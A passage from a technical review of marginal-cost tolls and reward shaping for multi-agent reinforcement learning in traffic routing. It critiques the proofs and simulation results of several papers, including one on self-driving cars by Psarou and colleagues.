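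A more serious weakness is that the score averages over sampled days, which may not resemble the days that trained cars produce. Suppose every driver in the ten-driver example chooses a road by tossing a coin on the sampled days. The average total is then 77.5 minutes whichever road a given driver takes, so all ten have an impact score of zero. But when all ten use the narrow road, any one of them could reduce the total by 9 minutes by switching. Sampling days from the selfish cars' own training would give a ranking that better reflects the problem the marginal cost is supposed to fix.

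Correlations in the sample can also distort the score. The 800,000 days were generated by several methods, including random choices and Dirichlet sampling, which draws random shares that add up to one. If a method first draws the share of cars on each route option and then assigns the cars, a car will tend to take option 1 on days when many others do too. Some of the difference between the car's averages then comes from the other cars, which could be one reason why so many scores are close to 30.

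The selective method also gives the learning cars unequal weights, with a β of 0.1 for some and 0 for the rest. Hoefer and Skopalik's example with two identical roads shows that such a mixture can lack an equilibrium even when every uniform weight has one. The Ingolstadt results show no sign of a problem, but the theory for a common β doesn't cover them.

### Estimating the cost from the delay on the road

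Outside a simulator, the marginal cost has to come from something measurable, because a road authority, for example, can't rerun Monday morning's traffic without one particular car. In some traffic models, a single travel time is enough.

Transport planners often use a delay curve from the US Bureau of Public Roads. It has the form

t = t₀ + a × n^q,

where t is the travel time with n cars on the road, t₀ is the travel time on the empty road, a is a constant that depends on the road's length and capacity, and the exponent q is usually 4. Knight's toll is the number of cars multiplied by the slope of the curve:

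n × (a × q × n^(q−1)) = q × (a × n^q) = q × (t − t₀).

The toll is the current delay multiplied by q, so it no longer depends explicitly on the number of cars or the constant a. Suppose two routes both take 12 minutes now, but on an empty road one would take 11 minutes and the other 6. The delays are then 1 and 6 minutes, and with q = 4 the tolls are worth 4 and 24 minutes. A selfish driver has no preference between the routes, but joining the second does far more harm. Like Knight's toll, this version treats traffic as continuous and includes the driver's own small share of the delay.

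*Real-time Adaptive Tolling Scheme for Optimized Social Welfare in Traffic Networks* (Sharon, Hanna and colleagues, 2017) turns this identity into a tolling method called Δ-tolling. The operator sets the toll on each road to a constant times the road's current delay, t − t₀, and tunes the constant. Each toll depends only on that road, so the method works on large networks without forecasting demand. The toll equals the marginal-cost toll if travel times follow the Bureau's curve with the same exponent on every road.

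Basing tolls on the current delay can make traffic swing back and forth between routes. Suppose everyone plans a trip using the latest tolls and travel times but drives one step later. An empty shortcut looks fast and has no toll, so all drivers choose it. It fills up and its toll jumps, so the next group all take the highway and the shortcut empties again. Red lights cause a similar problem because the toll spikes while traffic is stopped.

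Δ-tolling therefore changes each toll gradually:

new toll = R × q × (t − t₀) + (1 − R) × old toll.

The toll follows the current delay exactly when R = 1 and barely changes when R is close to 0. In the more detailed of Sharon and colleagues' two main traffic models, an R of about 0.0001 gave the best results.

That model includes traffic lights, limited road capacity and queues that block the roads behind them. Δ-tolling raised social welfare by 33% in simulated downtown Austin and by 26% in Sioux Falls. Welfare here combines the value of drivers' time, which varies by driver, with the tolls they pay, and assumes that the authority returns the revenue. The average trip fell by 24% in Austin, from 20.7 to 15.6 minutes, and by 19% in Sioux Falls, from 24.7 to 19.9 minutes. The paper gives these reductions as 32% and 24% because it divides the time saved by the new average instead of the old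 one.

The gains were much smaller in a simpler model in which travel times follow the Bureau's curve and the tolls provably match the marginal cost: average travel time fell by 3.8% in Sioux Falls and 0.6% in Austin. Sharon and colleagues attribute the difference to queues. In the simple model, a road can carry more traffic than its capacity, only more slowly, while in the detailed one the excess cars block other roads. Tolls help much more when they prevent such blockages, although in the detailed model the delay multiplied by a constant only roughly approximates the marginal cost.

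### Learning with a self-computed toll

Ramos, da Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-based reinforcement learning for efficient equilibria in route choice*, put the same formula inside the reward. In their method, toll-based Q-learning, each driver keeps a running estimate of the reward for each route, usually picks the route with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another at random. At the end of a trip the driver's navigation device compares the actual travel time with the time on an empty road, and the reward is

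−t − q × (t − t₀).

This is a shaped reward with a social weight of 1, and it requires no replay or information about other drivers. The formula holds for any delay curve with a constant term and a single power of the traffic volume, including straight lines. If the exponent differs between roads, the device has to apply the formula to each road separately.

Calculating the toll after the trip also makes it more accurate. Ramos and colleagues use the ten-driver example to show what happens if an authority instead announces a toll each day based on the previous day's traffic. Suppose six drivers use the narrow road on the first day, ten on the second and five on the third. The announced tolls are 0, 6 and 10, while the correct ones are 6, 10 and 5. On the third day the drivers have reached the social optimum, but those on the narrow road pay twice the correct toll.

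The method did well in simulations of 15 road networks with up to 360,600 drivers. The table shows how far average travel time remained above the optimum after 10,000 simulated days. The difference reward in this comparison came from a central computer that had access to the average travel time with and without each driver.

| Network | Selfish learners | Difference reward | Toll-based Q-learning |
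|---|---|---|---|
| Anaheim | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 3.9% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Sioux Falls | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Average of all 15 | 9.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Ramos and colleagues report that trips became 9.1% faster on average. Most of that gain comes from small artificial networks designed to show how badly selfish routing can perform. In one of them, selfish learners took 33% longer than necessary. On the three networks modeled on real places, the gain was 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points.

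The proof that the learners eventually reach the social optimum has a gap. The proof requires drivers to try every route infinitely often, but in the algorithm the probability of trying a random route shrinks by a constant factor every day, typically to 99.9% of its previous value. A driver therefore experiments on only about 1,000 days, however long training lasts. The simulations are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

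Toll-based Q-learning treats a minute of toll like a minute of driving. In GTQ-learning, the version by Ramos and colleagues for drivers with differing preferences, each driver has a number η between 0 and 1, and experiences a trip as costing (1 − η) × time + η × toll. The algorithm charges

toll = marginal cost / η + t.

Substituting this into the driver's cost gives (1 − η) × t + marginal cost + η × t, which equals t + marginal cost. Because η cancels, all drivers rank the routes as if they had the same preferences. But the tolls are high. Someone with a low η, who cares little about money, pays more for the same trip, and even an uncongested road carries a toll equal to its travel time.

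GTQ-learning can return part of the toll revenue in equal shares to everyone with the same origin and destination. Ramos and colleagues argue that an equal payment doesn't affect which route is best. This is nearly true when hundreds of people make the same trip, as in their version of Sioux Falls. But in a group of three, if the authority refunded everything, each driver would get back a third of their own toll, which would weaken the incentive by a third. The Ingolstadt simulation has 306 origin–destination pairs for 1,035 vehicles, or about three vehicles per pair.

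Drivers can also lower their tolls by overstating their η. Every 100 days, the system counts how often each driver took a route that was not the best one under their reported preferences. If the count is higher than random experimenting would produce, the driver pays a penalty equal to the total marginal cost of their trips in that period. In the simulations, misreporting raised average travel time by less than 1%, and the penalties removed almost all of that increase.

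All these local formulas use a driver's own delay to measure the harm to others, which works well when everyone on a road slows down together but poorly when some people make others wait. In the sample matrix, car 1 had priority at the junction, and neither of the other two cars delayed it. If nothing else slowed it down, its travel time equaled the time on an empty road, and the formulas would charge it nothing, even though the replay shows that it delayed car 3 by 21 seconds.

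### Adjusting tolls while drivers learn

Δ-tolling changes the tolls while drivers are still reacting to earlier ones. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, analyze when such a combination settles at the social optimum. Two updates take place at every step:

new choices = (1 − γ) × old choices + γ × response to the current tolls

new toll = (1 − b) × old toll + b × marginal cost at the current choices.

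The step sizes γ and b both shrink over time, and b shrinks faster, so that b/γ goes to zero. The tolls eventually change so slowly that drivers can treat them as fixed. The second update has the same form as smoothed Δ-tolling, with b in place of R, but the operator calculates the marginal cost from the traffic volume and the slope of the delay curve, so the curve doesn't need a particular shape.

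The ten-driver example shows why small steps help. If traffic is continuous and drivers settle into equilibrium after every change, a toll of p minutes on the narrow road brings traffic there to 10 − p, and the marginal cost is also 10 − p. With b = 1, the toll alternates between 0 and 10, and the road between full and empty. With b = 0.25, the toll rises from 0 to 2.5, 3.75 and 4.4, approaching the correct value of 5.

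Once the choices and tolls stop changing, the toll on each road equals the marginal cost, so, as with Knight's toll, moving a little traffic from one road to another can't reduce the total cost. If the total cost is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, this point is the only minimum, so the outcome is optimal.

An operator could instead adjust each toll in whichever direction reduces total cost. Maheshwari and colleagues give a two-road example in which nearly all the points where this gradient method can stop are inefficient. If a toll is so high that nobody uses the road, lowering it slightly still attracts nobody, so total cost doesn't change and the method stops. The marginal-cost rule keeps lowering the toll on an empty road, because there is nobody there to delay, and eventually drivers return.

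These results require exactly one equilibrium for every set of tolls, and that equilibrium must not jump when the tolls change slightly. The total cost must be strictly convex. The drivers must also reach the equilibrium whenever the tolls stay fixed, which Maheshwari and colleagues assume but do not prove. Their road model treats traffic as continuous, but with ten whole cars and no toll, the example has two equilibria, so the theorem does not apply to it.

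Even under these assumptions, the 2025 paper proves only that the tolls reach the optimum on general road networks when they start close enough to it. An earlier version, *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022), proves convergence from any starting point for parallel roads between two places, in the limit where drivers almost always choose the lowest-cost road.

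An operator who waited for drivers to settle before each toll adjustment could take decades to find the right tolls if drivers learned as slowly as the selfish cars on the two-route network.

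## What the marginal-cost term does to learning

Adding the marginal cost to a reward can improve the result of training in two ways. It can move the equilibrium, so that agents behave differently even after they have finished learning. In the ten-driver example, a weight of 1 moves the equilibrium from nine or ten drivers on the narrow road to five. The term can also help agents reach an unchanged equilibrium sooner. On the two-route network, it can help only in this second way, because the selfish equilibrium is already the social optimum. Faster learning there therefore doesn't show that the term would repair a bad equilibrium elsewhere.

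### Shaping that cannot move the equilibrium

Extra rewards can teach an agent unintended behavior. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) describe how Randløv and Alstrøm tried to train an agent to ride a bicycle from one point to another. They added a reward for every moment the bicycle stayed upright, and the agent learned to ride in circles.

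Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number P(s), a rough guess at how promising that state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γ × P(s′) − P(s),

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts a reward that comes one step later. P is different from the potential function of a game, such as Rosenthal's Φ. It rates the states an agent passes through, while Φ tracks what players gain by switching.

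Suppose P is minus the distance to the destination in kilometers, and γ is 1. Riding a kilometer closer earns 1 point, riding a kilometer away loses 1, and a full circle earns nothing. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted extras add up to

γᴺ × P(final state) − P(first state),

because every P in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets P to zero in the final state, only −P(first state) is left. The agent can't change where it starts, so the extras can't change which policy is best.

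Ng and colleagues proved this for a single agent. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the result to several agents in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. If the others' policies are fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, so its best response stays the same. An equilibrium is a set of best responses, so the equilibria stay the same too. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) also proved that the equilibria are unchanged in games with many states where the players' interests may conflict.

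Potential-based shaping can still affect how agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko show that, for a learner that keeps a table of estimated values, this shaping is equivalent to raising each starting estimate by P(s). Different starting estimates lead agents to try different actions early on, and they may then settle in a different equilibrium if the game has several. In the ten-driver example, potential-based shaping might lead selfish drivers to settle with nine on the narrow road instead of ten, but it could never make five an equilibrium.

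The marginal-cost term depends on which route a commuter takes, so it is not potential-based shaping. With four other drivers on the narrow road, the marginal cost is 4 minutes there and zero on the wide road. Potential-based shaping would add the same −P(first state) for either route, because a commuter makes only one choice a day.

Whether an added term preserves the equilibria also depends on the reward it is added to. The difference reward adds Tⱼ, the others' total cost without agent j, to the shared reward −T. Agent j's route doesn't affect Tⱼ, so the difference reward has the same equilibria as the shared reward, but these generally differ from the equilibria of the selfish reward.

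Most shaping in practice lacks the potential-based guarantee, as Urgun and Gungor (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*. They trained two simulated chefs in the cooking game Overcooked, in a kitchen where a counter separates the chefs and one has to pass ingredients to the other. The game's built-in bonuses go only to the chef who performs the rewarded action, such as putting an ingredient into the pot. The chefs failed to learn to cooperate with those bonuses, but succeeded when Urgun and Gungor divided the same bonuses equally between the chefs. A difference reward would also have credited both chefs, because neither could make soup alone in that kitchen.

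### The claim that equilibria stay the same

Psarou and colleagues (2025) nevertheless state that their marginal-cost reward preserves the system's equilibria. They consider this crucial, because critics could otherwise dismiss the improvement as "optimizing a different problem".

The proof considers one self-driving car, j, that can switch from route 0 to route 1 while everyone else's route stays fixed. Let δ be the change in j's own travel time and Δ the change in the other self-driving cars' travel times, summed after applying tanh. The argument has four steps.

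1. The replay without j is the same whichever route j takes, so it drops out of the comparison.
2. The switch therefore changes j's shaped cost by δ + β × Δ.
3. Assume that δ and Δ always have the same sign, so that whatever is better for j is also better for the others. Psarou and colleagues call this "aligned externality".
4. Then δ + β × Δ has the same sign as δ for every β from zero upwards. The car prefers the same route at every weight, and the equilibria don't change.

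The conclusion depends entirely on the third step. The paper states that the proof "can easily be extended to bigger networks", but this is true only where the assumption holds, and the assumption fails in the ten-driver example. When nine drivers are on the narrow road, one who leaves loses a minute and saves each of the other eight a minute, so δ is 1 and Δ is −8. The shaped cost of leaving is 1 − 8β, and the driver leaves once β exceeds one eighth. When all ten are on the narrow road, a driver who leaves loses no time and saves the others 9 minutes in total, so any positive β breaks that equilibrium.

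Psarou and colleagues also cover the case where δ and Δ have opposite signs. They write that the equilibria remain intact for every β up to a limit, β_max, but this is true by definition, because they define β_max as the highest weight at which the driver still prefers the same route. For the equilibrium with nine drivers, β_max is one eighth.

For the two-route network, a direct check is better evidence than the proof. Psarou and colleagues took each of the 1,024 joint choices of the ten self-driving cars, switched each car in turn to its other route, and checked whether that car gained. With selfish rewards, the only equilibrium was all ten cars taking route 0, the shorter one. It remained the only equilibrium at β = 0.3 and at higher weights up to 100.

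They also tried negative weights, which reward a car for delaying others, and found several equilibria. A negative weight can make a car reject a route that is better for everyone, itself included. If switching to route 0 saves a car 5 seconds and saves the others 20, and the delays enter the reward without the squeeze, a car with a weight below −0.25 gets a higher reward by staying on route 1.

Most of the paper's experiments on this network used β = 200, which is outside the range of the check. The result probably holds there too. A switch away from the equilibrium that doesn't raise a car's reward at β = 0 or β = 100 could raise it at β = 200 only if the others' gain, as measured in the reward, were between 1/200 and 1/100 of the car's own loss.

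The two interests coincide on this network because of the priority rule at the junction. A car on route 1 has a longer trip and also makes the cars on route 0 wait, so leaving route 1 helps everybody. Psarou and colleagues designed the network this way and acknowledge that the selfish equilibrium and the social optimum rarely coincide in complex systems.

Where individual and collective interests conflict, a term that preserved the equilibria would be of little use. After learning, social agents would be in one of the same equilibria as selfish agents, with the same travel times. At best, the term could lead them to a better equilibrium if there were several. To do better than every selfish equilibrium, they need a different problem to optimize. The term is therefore meant to change the problem, which is the objection Psarou and colleagues wanted to avoid.

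### Rewards that are aligned and easy to learn from

The sample matrix from the two-route network may show why agents reach the same equilibrium sooner with the marginal-cost term. Car 3 took the shorter route and lost 21 seconds because of car 1. While other cars are still experimenting with the priority route, the shorter route can look slow to a selfish learner, although it is the better choice once everyone takes it. The marginal-cost term counts those 21 seconds against car 1, which makes the priority route less attractive from the start.

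In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) distinguish two properties that an individual reward should have. Let G be a measure of the whole group's performance, such as −T.

A reward is factored if, whenever one agent alone changes its choice, its reward and G move in the same direction. Wolpert and Tumer prove that a reward is factored exactly when, for any fixed choices of the others, it is an increasing function of G. The shared reward −T is factored, and so is the difference reward −T + Tⱼ, because Tⱼ is constant once the others' choices are fixed. The selfish reward is not factored in the ten-driver example, because the tenth driver to join the narrow road loses nothing while G falls by 9 minutes. In that example, the shaped reward is factored at any β between 0.8 and 1.25, the same range that leads to the optimum.

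Learnability is a ratio of signal to noise:

average change in the reward when only the agent's own choice changes / average change in the reward when only the others' choices change.

A higher ratio makes it easier for an agent to distinguish its own effect on its reward from the effects of other agents, so it can learn more quickly which of its choices raise its reward.

Wolpert and Tumer note that a reward usually can't be both perfectly factored and perfectly learnable. A perfectly learnable reward would depend only on the agent's own choice. But in the ten-driver example, the narrow road is the right choice when four other drivers are on it and the wrong one when five are, so a factored reward has to depend on what the others choose.

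They also warn that it isn't enough to require that any change that benefits every agent raises G. Selfish drivers satisfy this condition automatically when G is the sum of their individual rewards, yet rush-hour traffic is still bad because drivers choose separately, and each choice may help one person while hurting others.

The ten-driver example shows why a difference reward is less noisy than a shared one. Suppose driver j takes the narrow road on Monday along with seven others, and the total is 84 minutes. On Tuesday j tries the wide road, which is better for the group, but all nine others take the narrow road and the total rises to 91. The shared reward falls from −84 to −91, so j's improvement looks like a mistake. Without j, the others' total would be 69 minutes on Monday and 81 on Tuesday, so the difference reward rises from −15 to −10.

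The same thing happens on average. If each of the other nine independently takes the narrow road on two days out of three, an average of six are on it. Agent j should then take the wide road, because joining the narrow one adds 3 minutes to the total.

| Reward for driver j | Average on narrow road | Average on wide road | Standard deviation on narrow road | Standard deviation on wide road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
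| Selfish | −7 | −10 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Shared | −81 | −78 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Difference | −13 | −10 | 2.8 | 0 |

The selfish reward is the steadiest, but it favors the wrong road. The shared and difference rewards both favor the wide road by 3 minutes. If j tries each road equally often, measuring that gap to the same precision takes about six times as many days with the shared reward as with the difference reward.

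The disadvantage grows with the size of the group. In a town with 100 drivers and ten separate pairs of roads like this one, the shared reward also includes the travel times of 90 people whom j never meets, but the gap is still only 3 minutes. Driver j would need about 70 times as many days as with the difference reward, in which those 90 travel times cancel out.

If the aligned-externality assumption holds on the two-route network, the selfish reward is already factored, so any faster learning with the marginal-cost term must come from a clearer signal or from some other change in how the algorithms behave.

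One such change is the size of the rewards, which at β = 200 are far larger than selfish rewards. UCB, one of the learning algorithms in the paper, picks the route with the highest average reward plus a bonus for routes it has rarely tried. Without rescaling, larger rewards make that bonus count for less, so the agent settles sooner. UCB did converge faster when Psarou and colleagues raised β from 10 to 100, while MAPPO hardly changed. Multiplying the selfish reward by a similar factor would show how much of the gain comes from scale alone.

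### Early experiments with difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer tested these ideas on a version of the El Farol bar problem, where 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x × e^(−x/6) to the group, which is highest at six visitors, so an even spread of 24 visitors per night leaves the bar badly overcrowded. They calculate that the difference reward is about 11 times as learnable as the shared reward when attendance is even, although their formula gives about 23. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer simulated the same problem in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* and found that agents with the difference reward reached optimal performance. Agents with the shared reward did worse, and agents rewarded with an equal share of their night's value did worst.

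Removing an agent is one possible comparison, but not always the best. Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* also defines the "aristocrat utility", which compares the group's result with the average result over the agent's own possible choices. If the other nine behave as in the table above and j picks each road half the time, measuring the 3-minute gap takes half as many days with this utility as with removal.

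One experiment gave each of 100 faulty measuring devices an agent that decided whether to include it. The goal was to make the errors cancel out. Agents given the shared reward had difficulty learning. The aristocrat utility worked best, and at 1,000 devices it outperformed a simple search by up to a factor of 20. Under the reward that replaced an agent's action with a fixed default, results improved no faster as the number of devices grew than they did with random choice.

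*Aligning social welfare and agent preferences to alleviate traffic congestion* (Tumer, Welch and Agogino, 2008) applies the difference reward to commuting. In its simulation, 1,000 drivers share one road and each chooses one of nine departure slots, each with room for 250. Trips in the middle slot are worth the most to the city. Drivers beyond a slot's capacity stay on the road and add to the traffic in the next slot. In a harsher version, congestion also reduces the number who get through. If 300 drivers are on the road, only 205 finish their trip and 95 remain.

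The drivers learned for 400 simulated days and picked a slot at random one day in twenty. Tumer and colleagues summarize the results as a share of the best possible performance:

| Drivers' reward | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|
| Difference reward | 93–96% |
| Shared reward | 63–68% |
| Local reward | 48–72% |
| None (random choice) | 62–64% |

The shared reward was perfectly factored, but it worked hardly better than no learning because one driver's effect was hard to distinguish from those of 999 others. With the local reward, which was the value of a driver's own slot, the city's results improved for about 70 days, then got worse as more drivers discovered the best slots and overcrowded them.

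In a second experiment, all 1,000 drivers wanted to arrive in the middle slot, and Tumer and colleagues measured how punctual they were. Under the harsher congestion model, drivers who learned to maximize their own punctuality reached 75% to 80% of the optimum. Drivers who learned from a difference reward reached about 90%, so drivers were more punctual on average when they did not directly maximize their own punctuality. Tumer and colleagues acknowledge that a human driver could still gain an advantage by ignoring the agent's advice.

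Grunitzki, De Oliveira Ramos and Cetertich Bazzan (2014), in *Individual versus Difference Rewards on Reinforcement Learning for Route Choice*, studied the choice of routes rather than departure times. They compared IQ-learning, in which drivers minimize their own travel time, with DQ-learning, which uses a difference reward based on the whole system's travel time. DQ-learning produced a lower overall travel time than the other methods they tested. The later comparison by Ramos and colleagues gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Across 15 networks, the difference reward removed, on average, nearly all of the selfish learners' excess travel time.

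Devlin and colleagues combined difference rewards with potential-based shaping. In their beach problem, 100 agents choose among five sections of a beach, each of which is best with seven visitors. The best solution is to crowd most of the agents into one section and leave seven in each of the others. Agents did poorly with local rewards, better with the shared reward, and better still with the difference reward. The shared reward was more useful here than in the commuting experiment, perhaps because there were a tenth as many agents.

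Adding potential-based shaping to the difference reward made the agents converge 23.8 times faster. We can infer little from this figure about problems with unknown solutions, because Devlin and colleagues wrote a potential that assigned each agent, by its number, to a particular section. They also tested a method that doesn't require knowing the solution, which keeps the shared reward and uses the group's result without the agent as the potential P. This method preserves the equilibria of the shared reward. It did significantly better than the shared reward alone, but worse than the shared reward with the hand-written potential.

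### Agents that act in turn

All the arguments so far hold the others' choices fixed. But in the traffic simulations, later cars can react to an earlier car's route, and when they do, the replayed baseline Tⱼ varies with that route.

This can reverse the sign of the difference reward. In the ten-driver example, suppose seven drivers leave first, five on the narrow road and two on the wide one. Driver j leaves next. The last two drivers see which road j took, and both take the other one.

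| | j takes the narrow road | j takes the wide road |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers on the narrow road | 6 | 7 |
| Total, T | 76 | 79 |
| Total without j, the last two keeping their routes | 65 | 69 |
| Difference reward | −11 | −10 |

The group saves 3 minutes if j takes the narrow road, but j's reward is higher on the wide one. The baseline is 4 minutes higher when j takes the wide road, because the last two drivers then crowd the narrow road and the replay treats their choice as independent of j's.

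The check of all 1,024 joint choices doesn't address this problem, because it switches one car at a time and keeps every other car on its route, including cars that depart later and might have reacted to the switch.

Wolpert and colleagues warned that their guarantee no longer holds when one agent's action affects the later states of others. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) identifies which baselines are safe for a team that acts in a fixed order and shares one reward, such as several language models that each build on the previous one's output. An agent cannot affect the actions that came before its own, so a baseline that depends only on those actions is the same for all of the agent's choices. Subtracting it from the team's reward therefore never changes which choice is best.

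Many baselines meet this condition. Deshmukh and colleagues measure the noise in an agent's reward by averaging the reward over the ways the later agents might respond and squaring the result. They prove that this square is smallest on average when the baseline is the team's expected reward given only the earlier actions, averaged over the agent's own possible choices and the later agents' responses to each. They call the resulting reward the Sequential Aristocrat Utility because it extends the aristocrat utility to agents that take turns. In the example, if driver j picks each road half the time, the baseline is −77.5 and the reward is +1.5 on the narrow road and −1.5 on the wide one, which ranks the roads correctly.

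A small change would also make the traffic replays safe. After removing car j, the simulator could let every later car choose again, using its current policy and what it would see without j. The baseline would then depend on the earlier cars and the later cars' policies, but not on j's route. The number of replays would stay the same, but the measured cost would include changes in other cars' routes as well as their delays.

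COSAC itself avoids replays. It records a batch of runs and fits a simple model in which each agent's action adds a certain amount to the team's reward. For each agent, it then samples how the later agents would act under their current policies, without running the task again. The agent's credit, estimated with the model, has two parts. The direct effect is the value of the agent's action compared with its own average. The indirect effect is how much its action changes the later agents' contributions, which is zero if they don't react.

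In a test with 16 agents and known correct credits, COSAC's squared error was 30 times lower than that of a method that gives every agent the shared reward. Deshmukh and colleagues also trained teams of language models and measured regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward during training. COSAC's regret on Python programming was 61% lower than the shared-reward method's. On science questions, it was 17% lower than that of the best competing method that also doesn't train a separate network to estimate values.

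The simple model would not suit traffic, because a car's effect on the total depends on who else is on the road. Deshmukh and colleagues also tested a version with terms for pairs of agents. That version would fit the ten-driver example exactly, because the total on the narrow road, n × n, is the sum of one term for each driver and one for each pair. Where delay rises with the fourth power of traffic, as in the Bureau of Public Roads curve, an exact fit would need terms for groups of up to five cars.

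## What simulations with self-driving cars found

Psarou and colleagues tested marginal-cost rewards on four simulated road networks. On the artificial two-route network, the reward saved roughly ten seconds per trip compared with selfish cars. The other three networks copy real streets, where the selfish equilibrium and the social optimum differ and the reward has more to correct. The largest saving they report on those networks works out to about one second per trip.

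### The two-route network

In the 2025 experiment on this network, 22 people made the same trip for 200 days, and all ended up on the shorter route, where traffic has to give way at the junction. Ten of them then switched to cars that learned from scratch, while the other twelve kept to the shorter route. Psarou and colleagues trained the cars with three algorithms, IDQN, MAPPO and UCB. They set the social weight to 200 and applied the hyperbolic tangent to each delay before using it in the reward. The social cars counted delays to all other drivers. The table shows average travel times in seconds over the last 100 days, when the cars no longer experimented. The last column is calculated from the other two.

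| Algorithm | Reward | Ten cars | Twelve human drivers | All 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | Selfish | 65.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| UCB | Social | 57.9 | 51.2 | 54.2 |
| MAPPO | Selfish | 62.0 | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| MAPPO | Social | 57.7 | 51.1 | 54.1 |
| IDQN | Selfish | 64.1 | 70.3 | 67.5 |
| IDQN | Social | 59.2 | 51.7 | 55.1 |

The self-driving cars saved 4 to 8 seconds each and the human drivers 13 to 19. Human drivers gained more because they wait at the junction whenever a self-driving car takes the priority route. The results hardly changed when SUMO added random variation to the traffic. Social cars averaged 57 to 60 seconds and the human drivers around them 51 to 52.

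These savings reverse a slowdown that the learning cars had caused. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) measured an average travel time of 53.1 seconds on this network with only human drivers, in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, an earlier version of their paper on cities and machine learning. The social cars brought the average back to within about two seconds of that. They could not improve on it, because the human drivers were already at the optimum.

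The 2025 paper on marginal costs reports that the selfish cars failed to reach the optimal solution, but this partly depends on when training stops. The faster social learners were close to the optimum after about 100 days. In the earlier study, selfish MAPPO cars trained for about 8,000 days and finished at 57.4 seconds, with 51.2 for the human drivers, practically the same as with the social reward. Selfish Q-learning cars still took almost 69 seconds after the same amount of training. The marginal-cost term therefore seems to have shortened MAPPO's training by thousands of days, and it may be the reason Q-learning succeeded at all. The comparison is rough, since the two studies may have configured the algorithms differently.

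Psarou and colleagues also varied the weight, β. UCB reached the optimum after about 300 days at β = 10, and sooner at 100 and 200. MAPPO learned about equally fast at 10 and 100. IDQN needed about 400 days at every weight they tried except 0.3, where it did not converge. They chose 200 for the main experiments based on these results.

A weight of 200 is extreme. Because of the hyperbolic tangent, holding up one other driver for a few seconds reduces a car's reward as much as adding 200 seconds to its own trip, which is longer than three whole trips. The cars still saved time themselves only because the same routes are best for everyone on this network.

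The experiment also depends on the human drivers not switching routes. The network has a second equilibrium, in which all 22 drivers take the longer route and average 65.9 seconds. Traffic cannot reach that equilibrium with twelve people fixed on the shorter route. In some runs of the earlier study, human drivers could switch routes in response to the selfish cars. IPPO and MAPPO cars still converged in those runs, but traffic drifted to the longer route, and the overall average rose to between 70 and 72 seconds. The marginal-cost experiments do not show whether social cars would prevent that drift.

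### Saint-Arnoult

The second 2025 experiment used the streets of Saint-Arnoult, a small French town, with 111 drivers who each chose from three routes. Ten drivers switched to cars that learned with UCB for 300 days at β = 0.3 and were then tested for 10 days. The table gives total travel times in seconds, with the standard deviation across repeated runs in parentheses. The last row is the difference between the first two.

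| | Selfish reward | Counting delays to learning cars only | Counting delays to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 111 drivers | 27,493.92 (15.55) | 27,494.81 (2.96) | 27,488.84 (0.74) |
| Ten learning cars | 1,855.05 (2.55) | 1,851.31 (1.58) | 1,847.85 (3.37) |
| 101 human drivers | 25,638.87 | 25,643.50 | 25,640.99 |

With the full marginal cost, the total fell by 5 seconds, or 0.02%. That is a twentieth of a second per driver and a third of the standard deviation between selfish runs, so it isn't evidence that the reward improved traffic. With the narrower version, which ignores delays to human drivers, the total rose by about a second, which is also too small to be meaningful. In both versions, the human drivers' total was slightly higher than with selfish cars.

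The cars' own total travel time fell by 7.2 seconds, which is large compared with the variation between runs. Almost all of that came from one car with an unusually long trip, which fell from 400.3 to 393.2 seconds. The other nine together saved at most a second. Psarou and colleagues emphasize that more than half of the cars had shorter trips. Six of the ten did when the reward counted everyone, but one of those saved 0.03 seconds and another 0.18. If only changes larger than the standard deviations count, four cars had shorter trips, two had longer ones and four stayed about the same. Under the narrower version of the reward, only four cars had shorter trips, even counting the smallest changes.

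The clearest difference in the table is that the standard deviation for all drivers fell from 15.55 seconds with selfish cars to 0.74 seconds with social cars. This suggests that social cars settled on similar routes in every run while selfish cars did not, which would fit the faster learning on the two-route network. The evidence is weak, though, because the cars' own total did not become steadier.

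One reason for the tiny effect may be that β = 0.3 gave very little weight to other drivers' delays. If the reward measures time in seconds, as the paper's tables do, the hyperbolic tangent limits the penalty for delaying a driver to 0.3 seconds, even if that driver loses a minute. A car would then give up a route that saves it 5 seconds only if that route delayed at least 17 more people than the alternative. Ten cars out of 111 also can't change the total much, whatever their reward.

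The paper gives the number of joint choices as 3¹¹⁰, but the ten learning cars have only 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Simulating all of these, with the human drivers' routes fixed, would have shown how much time could be saved. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the social cars missed a large improvement or achieved most of a very small one. Psarou and colleagues repeat the Saint-Arnoult totals in the short conference version of May 2026, but leave out the claim that the reward preserves the equilibria.

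### Ingolstadt and Provins

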